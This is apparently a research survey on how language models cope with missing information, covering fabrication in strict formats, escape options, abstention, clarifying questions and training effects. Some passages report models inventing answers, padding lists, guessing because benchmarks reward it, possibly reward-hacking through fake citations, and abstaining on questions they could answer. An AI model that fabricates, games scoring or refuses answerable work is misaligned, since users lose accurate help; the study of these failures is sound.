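To stop models from guessing, Usman added a system instruction that told them not to infer sentiment and to say explicitly when there was no reaction data. This cut fabrication from 39 to 4 percent in an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose. When the format had required fields, the instruction made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model.

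The instruction did work for phi-4, whose fabrication rate fell from 100 percent to zero because it left every field empty, though the form didn't allow that. Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. With only ten trials per model, a model that fabricated all ten times could have a true rate as low as 72 percent, so the instruction may have had a modest effect that the test couldn't detect.

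The same kind of instruction works very well when the format lets the model follow it. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot from November, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered some or all parts of a three-part question. For example, a student might ask about a degree, an English test and a grade average when the material covers only two of them. Without further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 percent.

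Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover a part, cut the rates to 0 and 6 percent. Llama then also withheld answers to 7 percent of the parts the material did cover. A stricter judge model put Haiku's rate at 85 percent before the change and 2 percent after, so the exact figures depend on the judge, but both judges found a large drop.

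Haiku could obey the "don't guess" instruction by writing "the material doesn't cover your grade average" in an otherwise helpful reply, but a required sentiment field has no room for such a sentence. Developers who add a strict format to an assistant that used to answer in prose should retest that instruction.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found no fabrication in 5,760 replies to questions about facts that the text never stated, whatever the prompt's format. The open models that invented reactions in prose were answering a different kind of question, which may explain the apparent conflict. A missing specific fact leaves an obvious gap, but a model can easily produce a plausible impression of public opinion from the topic of a post.

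### Missing the way out

A model may need to be told that it can give an honest reply, even when the format already allows one. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) asked GPT-5 for evidence that a letter on government from the year 659 advocates bicameralism, a legislature with two chambers. The letter contains no such evidence. When asked for 0 to 10 pieces of evidence, GPT-5 produced an average of 5.26 over 50 runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the model could say "There is no evidence for that!", the average fell to zero.

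Zero was already a permitted number, so the format didn't force GPT-5 to invent anything. With a range of 1 to 10, which ruled out zero, the same sentence cut the average from 7.36 to 0.16. All of this came from one run with eight items, and the sentence may have worked partly as a hint. The test also had no comparison text that advocated bicameralism, so a model that always claimed to find no evidence would have looked perfect.

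Real documents often contain only some of the items a form requires. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open models 558 documents and asked for a list with a minimum number of items. In one example, an email contained one request, but the schema required three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, the sentence after it and "Thanks, Alan".

When the software required more items than the document contained, 90.1 percent of the lists had too many items. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced that to 51.0 percent, so the escape option helped far more here than it helped the small models with the post. Most of the surplus entries were real text from the document, and about half would pass a check that each entry occurs in the source.

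Other repairs had drawbacks too. When the schema stated a minimum but didn't enforce it, telling the models that fewer items were fine cancelled the minimum's average effect, but they then missed more of the true items. Sending the output back with the error message, as some software does automatically, raised padding from 10.0 to 69.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

A different problem arises when the model has all the information but every permitted answer is wrong. "Has the captain stopped drinking?" has no correct yes/no answer if the captain never drank. Kim and Jung (2026) created this situation in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* by deleting the correct option from multiple-choice maths questions. Models lost a point for choosing a wrong option but could reply "ABSTAIN" without losing any.

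The nine models still chose a wrong option in 9.9 to 52.2 percent of cases. Some of these errors could come from questions the model couldn't solve anyway, so Kim and Jung also measured the rate on only the questions that each model had answered correctly in every earlier run. It was still 8.6 to 45.5 percent. Telling the model to abstain if no listed option was valid helped much more than raising the penalty. For Gemini-3.0-Flash, this instruction cut the rate on solved questions from 31.2 to 9.1 percent, and the rate was between 9.1 and 10.2 percent whether the penalty was half a point, one point or two points.

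Newer models can also fail to choose an option for expressing uncertainty when nothing draws attention to the problem. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave GPT-6 Sol 162 exam-style questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". It chose that option for 8.6 percent of them. On research questions with the options yes, no and maybe, it chose "maybe" for 25.5 percent of the questions where that was correct, although there were only 55 of those.

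The same study tested Jev, a model that can only assign probabilities to options the user supplies. Jev chose "I don't know" for 10.5 percent of the unanswerable questions, so it gave nearly all the rest an unfounded answer from the list, even though some descriptions call it unable to hallucinate because it can't answer outside that list.

### Taking the way out too often

An escape option can also lead models to decline questions they would otherwise answer correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models logic problems whose premises always determined whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, because the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the problems.

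When the models had to answer those same problems without the option, they got about 66 percent right. Guessing would give 50 percent. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and $\alpha$ is the share it knows, then

$$0.66 = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx 0.32$$

The model therefore knew the answer in roughly a third of the abstentions, and the rest look like honest uncertainty. Ling and colleagues sometimes claim more than this. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4 percent of the problems in one set, and they present this as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But those abstentions look justified, because when the model was forced to answer the same problems, it got 52.5 percent right, which is no better than chance.

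For every 100 abstentions, the option prevented about 34 wrong answers but also about 66 right ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

Models abstained nearly as often when "Unknown" was replaced with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and one model's output described its use of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered scores by only 1.2 points, so overuse was worst on the questions closest to yes/no. The overuse largely disappeared in the larger Gemma models.

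An abstention rate means little unless we compare questions that have an available answer with questions that don't. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 194 questions about Arctic research. Each question had an explicit option to abstain, and a second version replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. In the table, five of the paper's eight models are below the average for the true/false problems, where the unanswerable items came from the same two problem sets.

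| Test and model | Abstained, no correct answer available | Abstained, correct answer available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, average of three small models | 85.1% | 34.5% | 50.6 |
| Arctic, ChatGPT Astra | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 |
| Arctic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.9% | 36.1% | 10.8 |
| Arctic, Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | 41.3% | 6.2 |
| Arctic, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.9 |
| Arctic, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.9 |

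Astra's 74.1 percent is weak evidence of well-placed caution, because Astra also abstained on most questions with a correct option. Wilcox and colleagues call those false abstentions, but many may be justified, since a model without access to the paper behind a question may be unable to answer it. Their published scores imply that when Astra answered a question with a correct option, it was right about 92 percent of the time. Sol answered almost everything and was right about 58 percent of the time. No expert checked the questions, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

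The difference between the two groups is much larger for the logic problems, probably because those problems contain everything a model needs to tell the groups apart. The other experiments also differ in how easy it is to detect missing or flawed information. GPT-5.5 used the escape option every time a post had no replies, which is a conspicuous gap. GPT-6 Sol rarely used it on flawed medical questions, which look like any other exam question. A model can also detect that it has no answer without detecting that the list has no correct one. A single rate of escape-option use would combine these separate abilities.

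### Qualifications that don't fit into yes or no

Sometimes the material does answer the question, but only with a qualification. Mohammadi found that most of the errors that remained after the "answer only from the material" instruction came from leaving the qualification out. For example, the material read "many job sites prohibit bots", and the answer was a flat "No". In another case, most programmes required a test score of 6.5, and the answer gave 6.5 as the score needed, without the "most".

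The models made these changes in prose, where they could have written "many" or "most". A yes/no rule would force them to leave such qualifiers out. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option doesn't solve this problem, because that answer is false when the material supports a qualified one.

It's hard to say how common the error is. The first judge model found unsupported additions in 2 percent of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8 percent of Llama's, while the stricter judge found them in 17 and 19 percent. In a blind check of 30 parts, Mohammadi's labels matched one judge's on 20 and the other's on 22. People and models could easily tell whether an answer was present, but they often disagreed about whether it was slightly too strong.

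### A yes/no format with a way out

For the train ticket, a workable format has three values, each defined in the prompt. The question also needs careful wording. If the ticket is refundable until the day before departure, minus a fee, a yes or no to "Is this ticket refundable?" leaves out those conditions. "If the holder cancels today, will they get any money back?" can be answered yes or no, provided the prompt includes today's date.

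| Value | When the model should use it |
|---|---|
| yes | The conditions give the holder some money back today |
| no | The conditions rule out any money back today |
| insufficient | The conditions don't settle the question |

The prompt should state that some tickets have no refund terms, since Kim and Jung's results suggest that such a warning helps. Constrained decoding can then limit the reply to the three values.

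To test the format, a developer could collect 100 tickets with a refund clause and make a copy of each with the clause deleted. A person has to read the copies, because another sentence, such as "all sales are final", might still answer the question. The developer should also count valid replies separately from replies the ticket supports, as *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) does, because all 200 replies could be valid even if half had no basis in the ticket.

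Here are invented results for three models:

| Model | Clause present: right | Clause present: wrong | Clause present: "insufficient" | Clause deleted: "insufficient" | Clause deleted: yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 38 | 92 | 8 |
| C | 90 | 3 | 7 | 85 | 15 |

Testing only on complete tickets would favor model A, and testing only on the copies would favor model B. Over all 200 items, A gets 50.5 percent right, barely more than a program that always prints "insufficient" would.

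The choice between B and C depends on how often real tickets lack the clause and on what happens to an "insufficient" reply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 real tickets lack it, and a clerk checks every ticket the model can't settle.

| Model | Wrong answers | Answers with no basis | Tickets for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 95 | 5 |
| B | 18 | 8 | 434 |
| C | 27 | 15 | 148 |

Model B avoids 16 more bad answers than C, but the clerk has to check 286 more tickets. The extra checking may be worth it for expensive tickets but not for cheap ones. The clerk would have less work if the format had a text field for the missing fact, such as the fare class, because the software could then ask the customer for it.

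## Why a model answers instead of asking

A chat model that replies in free text can always ask for a missing fact, but it usually answers anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

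Suppose a user asks what dose to give a dog but leaves out its weight. To ask a useful question, the model has to detect that information is missing, identify it as the weight, and ask for it. If it doesn't detect the gap, it states a dose. If it misidentifies the gap, it might ask what breed the dog is. If it identifies the gap but doesn't ask, it might assume the dog weighs 20 kilograms and reply "100 mg".

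The owner sees the same confidently stated dose whether the model failed to detect the missing information or detected it and answered anyway. To tell these failures apart, researchers ask the model about the question itself, read its written reasoning, or measure its internal activity.

### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that people had labelled for ambiguity. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one task the models labelled each question as ambiguous or not, and in another they replied to it. A judge model then recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

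Nine of the ten models recognised 55 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4 recognised 15 percent. In the answering task, the models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 percent but made clarifying questions even rarer. This matters for assistants that search before they reply, because a passage about the 1982 film Annie can lead them to answer confidently about that version when the user meant another.

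The labelling task does not show that models know when a question is ambiguous, because many also labelled clear questions ambiguous. Without the passages, at least three models labelled fewer than 40 percent of the clear questions correctly. A model that labelled 65 percent of all questions ambiguous at random would do about as well, correctly labelling 65 percent of the ambiguous questions and 35 percent of the clear ones. In the labelling task, the model is also prompted to look for other readings of the question, which it may never do when answering.

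In the answering task, Su and Cardie told the models to answer the question directly, so a model that answered instead of asking was partly just following instructions. The judge's counts also don't quite add up. If refusals were almost absent and at most about 5 percent of replies asked a question, nearly all the rest should be plain answers, but plain answers made up only about 80 percent of some models' replies.

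The paper dates from May 2026, but all ten models are from earlier generations, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models could often find an ambiguity when told to look for one, but they hardly ever raised it themselves. The results don't show how often a model noticed the ambiguity while answering.

### Maths problems with a piece removed

A model's written reasoning shows more directly what it noticed. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a test called CRITIC-math by removing either a premise or the goal from solvable problems. One original problem is to convert a bicycle's speed from 20 feet per minute to inches per second. Removing the premise leaves a question about the speed of a bicycle that "is traveling", while removing the goal leaves only a statement of the speed.

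Five reasoning models received each problem twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to reply with a clarification question if they needed information. The table shows how often the models asked on the easier of the test's two problem sets.

| Model | Premise missing, problem only | Premise missing, told it may ask | Goal missing, problem only | Goal missing, told it may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
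| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 49% | 4% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 22% | 52% | 35% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 51% | 19% | 35% |
| Grok 3 mini | 34% | 56% | 16% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 | 34% | 53% | 12% | 45% |

Every model did better when told it could ask questions, so part of the failure is that models don't ask even when they notice that information is missing. They rarely asked needless questions, doing so on less than 3 percent of the complete problems in this set and less than 9 percent in the harder one. But they still answered about half of the incomplete problems.

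DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus return their reasoning, so the researchers had a judge model read it for the cases where they failed to ask. When a premise was missing, the reasoning included a way of dealing with the gap, such as assuming a value, in 74 to 81 percent of failures. It included a recognition of the need to ask in only 19 to 28 percent. One model wrote that "the best approach here is to request more details", drafted the question, and then gave a final answer of ±2.

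Huang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the models notice that information is missing but lack the ability to ask for it. That fits the ±2 case. In most failures, though, the reasoning never treated the missing information as something the user could supply, and a model can assume a speed without noticing the assumption. The judge also read only the first ten steps of long reasoning, so it may have missed later doubts.

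When the goal was missing, by contrast, the models invented one in more than 90 percent of failures and recognised the need to ask in 5 percent at most. They may have learned this habit in training, because problems in maths datasets nearly always have a solution, so supplying whatever seems to be missing usually works.

In the easier set, when R1 guessed instead of asking about a missing premise, its reasoning was about twice as long as on complete problems.

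### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the reply

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, some with missing context and some about events after a model's training. They counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, whether it said "I don't know", added a caveat or asked for more information, so the scores don't show how often a model asked.

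The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of plainly unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did no better. The Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Two models with reasoning training abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. The researchers had deleted everything before the final question in the maths and science problems, and the reasoning models often made up the missing context. More reasoning tokens made them more accurate on solvable problems but didn't improve abstention, and made it worse on one set.

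When the judge read the reasoning as well as the reply, it found more expressions of uncertainty, which suggests that models sometimes noticed information was missing and answered anyway. But some of these models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise their own work routinely, so a doubtful phrase in the reasoning is weak evidence of this.

The training stages of Tülu 3, a family of open models, give some clues about the cause. Fine-tuning on example replies and then preference training improved abstention for most kinds of question. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during fine-tuning, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct maths answers and for following checkable instructions, lowered abstention again.

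The 24 percent figure comes from only two models, both trained to imitate other models' written reasoning, so it doesn't show that every kind of reasoning training has this effect. The judge was a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

### Which gap do models blame?

A model that notices a problem still has to work out what kind it is. It should search if a document is missing and ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous, but it may only need to reason more if the question is hard. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having models choose among these three responses in 650 cases. The table shows how often four models chose correctly for each kind of problem.

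| Model | Missing document | Ambiguous question | Problem too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 85% | 14% |

All four mostly blamed the user's question. A program that always did so would be right in 38 percent of cases, since 250 of the 650 questions were ambiguous. The best model in the test, Qwen2.5 72B, reached 55 percent, and Llama 3 70B reached 41. (For GPT-4o, the figures in the table imply an overall 41 percent, but the paper gives 49, so its exact numbers are uncertain.)

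In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the only document supplied is about classes in London. The model replies, "Are you referring to London?" This reply responds to the mismatch but treats the city as unclear, when the missing information is about New York classes. The user has to repeat a city that was already in the request.

Su and Cardie's models almost never asked the user a question, while Liu, Peng and colleagues' models asked far too readily. The difference is probably because Liu, Peng and colleagues' prompt listed asking the user as one of three options and didn't offer the option of answering immediately. In ordinary chat, a model can always answer immediately, so a low rate of asking there doesn't mean that it can't write a question.

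Models also misdescribe ambiguity when they find it. Su and Cardie compared models' explanations with human ones and found that models attributed ambiguity to shared names too often and to missing scope too rarely. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

Asking a model to name the missing fact could make its judgement more reliable, since a specific claim is easier to check than a verdict of "insufficient". In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe the missing fact five times for each question and kept the description closest in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then checked whether that fact was absent from the text.

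The repetition mattered because single runs disagreed. One text gave Metallica's 2004 earnings as $43.1 million "thanks to" a tour. Asked how much the band earned from the tour, the model called the text sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. (The benchmark's label is "sufficient", which is debatable, since the sum could include other income.)

The method was the most accurate of three on nine of the eleven datasets. On a set of customer-review questions, it scored 68 percent, against 62 for the better of the other two methods. But it scored only 70 percent against 83 on SQuAD v2, and 58 against 78 on FaithEval, whose texts are relevant but lack the answer. One likely reason is that the checker accepted reasonable inferences as evidence. This helps when the answer has to be inferred, but it also lets through answers that the text only seems to contain.

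### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of missing information in a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing text. A common tool is a linear probe. The researcher records an activation vector $h$ for many questions with known labels and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{unanswerable} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

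predicts the labels, with $\sigma$ again squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether a question is answerable.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models can judge their own answers fairly well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Both findings fit the idea that many failures happen because a model's response doesn't reflect its internal assessment.

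A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it when choosing a reply. A stronger test would shift the activation along $w$ and check whether the model starts abstaining. Failed probes are also hard to interpret. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) committed before running his experiments on invented citations to treating a probe that did no better than chance as a failure to transfer from one task to another, not as proof that the model had no such signal.

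Recognising an unfamiliar subject is also different from recognising an incomplete question. A signal that separates famous people from unknown ones could help with a question about an obscure poet's birthday, but it wouldn't help with the dog's dose, because dogs and prednisone are both familiar and the missing fact was never in the training data.

### When guessing scores better

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in a strict day-and-month format, but told it to answer only if it knew, so it could have declined. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

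Their account starts with pretraining. They prove that a base model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate when it classifies an even mix of true and false statements. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated it is. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't classify the ones it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

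The Good-Turing estimate is a standard way to estimate how much is missing from the data, using the share of facts that appear only once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, also uses it in its proof.

Chat training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests don't reward that. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and abstaining earns 0. A model whose guess is right with probability $p$ expects

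$$p - (1-p)c$$

from guessing, which is more than 0 whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 0$, guessing is the better choice if it has any chance of being right. A clarifying question also earns 0 if the test grades only the first reply.

Now suppose the test lets the user respond and grades the final answer. If the model is then right with probability $q$ and the question costs $k$ points of the user's patience, asking is worth

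$$q - (1-q)c - k$$

The table uses $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$.

| Penalty $c$ | Guess | Abstain | Ask, first reply graded | Ask, final answer graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worse than abstaining, but it gives the model no reason to ask if only the first reply is graded. Grading the final answer instead makes asking the best choice, even with no penalty, provided the user has the missing fact. If the user doesn't have it, $q$ stays at 0.3, and with no penalty asking is worth 0.2, which is less than guessing.

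Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is IFEval, which tests checkable format rules. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with an invented detail.

The paper proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the prompt, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers, so that answering improves the model's expected score only when it is more than $t$ confident. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

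They argue that adding a separate test for invented answers may not be enough, and compare the problem to a model's habit of opening with "Certainly". Developers can stop that habit by adding one test for it, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining more often lowers the score on every test that gives no credit for abstaining.

The theory fits questions about unknown facts better than underspecified questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to judge an answer about mobile phones when the user asked about phones but meant landlines, because the prompt doesn't show which the user meant. They list clarifying questions among the replies that earn no credit, but they don't model what happens after the user answers one.

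### Is the scoring really the cause?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument about incentives, claiming that a language model has to produce a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so it can only guess, however it is rewarded. The premise is largely right, but "I don't know" and "How much does your dog weigh?" are continuations too. Both CRITIC-math and *AbstentionBench* found that models produce such responses more often when a prompt invites them, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model answers or abstains.

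The best objection is that nobody has isolated the effect of the reward. Naboulsi came closest, by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The base models invented citations in 4.8 percent of cases and the chat-trained models in 56.7 percent. Asking for citations raised the rate in the chat-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

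Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the chat-trained models' output 86 percent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. So an evaluator who counts sources without checking them would reward invented ones.

However, he had also predicted that chat training would raise fabrication most where inventing a source was most tempting, and it didn't. His conclusion on whether the reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven." A model that has learned to follow instructions will produce more sources when asked for them, and so more false ones, whatever its training rewarded. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

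Other reviews are similarly cautious. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists rewards that favour answering as one of five hypotheses that still need testing. *The System Hallucination Scale* presents the scoring argument alongside a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input and the argument that human raters prefer replies that agree with them. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, also states that evaluations encourage guesses but do not directly cause false answers.

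Chat training doesn't always push models towards guessing. In the Tülu results, its early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question. The drop for missing context looks more like the result of too few examples, and the later drop is consistent with rewarding correct answers. Scoring is therefore probably one of several causes.

### Teaching a model to ask

Preference training can discourage clarifying questions even when annotators often prefer them. Suppose a question has two readings, and a direct answer fits the one the annotator has in mind 60 percent of the time. The annotator picks the direct answer when it fits and the clarifying question when it doesn't. In the formula for ideal preference training, with $\beta = 0.1$ as before, this 60 to 40 preference multiplies the odds of answering by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that asked half the time before training would ask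 less than 2 percent of the time afterward.

Annotators could compare the final answers instead, after the user has replied. If the model is right 90 percent of the time once it has asked, and annotators split evenly when both final answers are right or both are wrong, the conversation with the question wins 65 percent of comparisons. Under the same formula, the model then asks almost every time. If annotators dislike the extra turn and choose the quick answer in every tie, the conversation with the question wins only 36 percent, and the model again almost never asks. So labels based on later turns help, but the result depends heavily on how much annotators mind the extra turn.

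Fine-tuning on examples is simpler. Huang, Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to generate correct solutions to complete problems and clarifying questions for incomplete ones. They then trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 10,800 of these examples, one on the replies alone and the other on the reasoning as well. The table compares both versions with the official Qwen3-8B on the easier problem set. All three models were allowed to ask for clarification.

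| Model | Asks, premise missing | Asks, goal missing | Asks needlessly | Solves complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies | 78% | 95% | 4% | 73% |
| Trained on reasoning and replies | 57% | 63% | 1% | 81% |
| Official Qwen3-8B | 52% | 50% | 0% | 98% |

The version that learned only from replies asked most often and solved the fewest problems. Its needless questions can't explain the 24-point gap in problem-solving. The official model also had much more training in solving problems, so the new examples may not have caused the gap. But learning from the reasoning clearly reduced the gain in asking, which suggests that long reasoning makes a model more likely to fill in missing information itself.

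On harder problems, the version trained on replies asked needless questions on 13 percent of the complete ones. That would be annoying, because most real requests are probably complete. If 50 of every 1,000 problems lacked a premise, the model would ask a question on 39 of those and on roughly 125 of the 950 complete ones, so about three in four of its questions would be needless.

Imitation can also make a model worse at gathering information. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid the expected procedure and format of professional writing tasks from the model. The model could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who knew the hidden details, and GPT-4o then wrote the document. The score was the share of required items the document covered. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.50 as the questioner before fine-tuning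 and 0.46 after fine-tuning on invented conversations.

Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.65. A question earned 1 point if the simulated user needed at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. This scoring avoids judging whether a question sounds good. The maths examples may have been easier to imitate because each problem was missing one specific item, whereas a writing task leaves many things open.

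As published, the reward doesn't exclude sentences that an earlier question already uncovered, so asking for the same fact twice would earn two points. It also has no penalty for taking up the user's time. Every training task withheld some information, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a complete request.

Liu, Peng and colleagues try to prevent pointless questions by having the model draft a question before deciding what to do next. If the question has a single factual answer, the model searches for it. If several answers would fit, it asks the user. If the question just repeats the original request, the model reasons further. In the yoga example, the model would search for the answer to "Which classes are available in New York?" instead of asking the user.

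### Teaching a model to abstain

Training that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know" favours abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50 percent. But as with format rules, training can reward abstaining only if the model sometimes does it, and Naboulsi's open models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it.

Instructions can help without any training. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system message that described situations in which a model shouldn't answer. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without causing many unnecessary abstentions. They doubt that it improves the models' underlying judgement about uncertainty.

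As with escape options, more refusals aren't necessarily better, because it matters which questions the model declines. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 20. If it picks those 20 at random, it avoids 8 wrong answers and loses 12 right ones on average. If all 20 are questions it would get wrong, it avoids 20 wrong answers and loses no right ones.

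In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a score that separates these cases. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability $r_i$ that a model refuses question $i$ and the probability $w_i$ that it would answer wrongly:

$$\rho = \text{Corr}\big(\text{Rank}(r_i),\, \text{Rank}(w_i)\big)$$

A value of 1 means the model refuses more readily as questions get harder for it, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors. Pan and colleagues can't observe these probabilities in a single run, so they run the test once with refusals allowed, then make the model answer the questions it refused, and estimate the correlation from the two sets of results.

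Prompts that told models to be more cautious produced more refusals and fewer correct answers, but on average the index hardly moved. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a sizeable change. Such prompts mostly change how often a model refuses, and do little to improve its choice of which questions to refuse. Across the 16 models, model family predicted the index better than size did, which suggests that training matters. The index fell when the supplied text lacked the answer, much as Wikipedia passages made models less likely to ask clarifying questions in Su and Cardie's test.

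Newer models may invent fewer answers, but the differences between them are large. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its earlier models. For AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These are probably shares of the questions that each model didn't answer correctly, since GPT-5.5 can't have hallucinated on 86 percent of all questions if its accuracy was 57 percent, as the same page lists. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6 percent.

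GPT-5.5 can still abstain when the input is obviously empty, as it did in Usman's test, but neither result shows whether it would ask for a file that a user forgot to attach. A developer could measure this by adapting the train-ticket test to send each request with and without its attachment, then counting the questions the model asks.

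## Asking over many turns and stopping too early

A model can get a forgotten attachment by asking the user one question, but solving a situation puzzle takes many. On each turn, the player must keep several explanations in mind, choose a question that distinguishes between them, drop those the reply rules out, and decide whether to answer or ask again.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-eval-Strong*, describe this formally for SPLAT, their set of 975 situation puzzles. At turn $t$ the player has a state $\Gamma_t$, made up of the story, the questions and replies so far, and anything the player has inferred from them. Its aim is to find the explanation $S$ with the highest probability given that state:

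$$\hat{S} = \arg\max_S P(S \mid \Gamma_t)$$

This defines a good final answer, but not how to pick a question or when to stop.

### How much a reply can tell the player

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the player thinks the reply will be "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, the reply gives it, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

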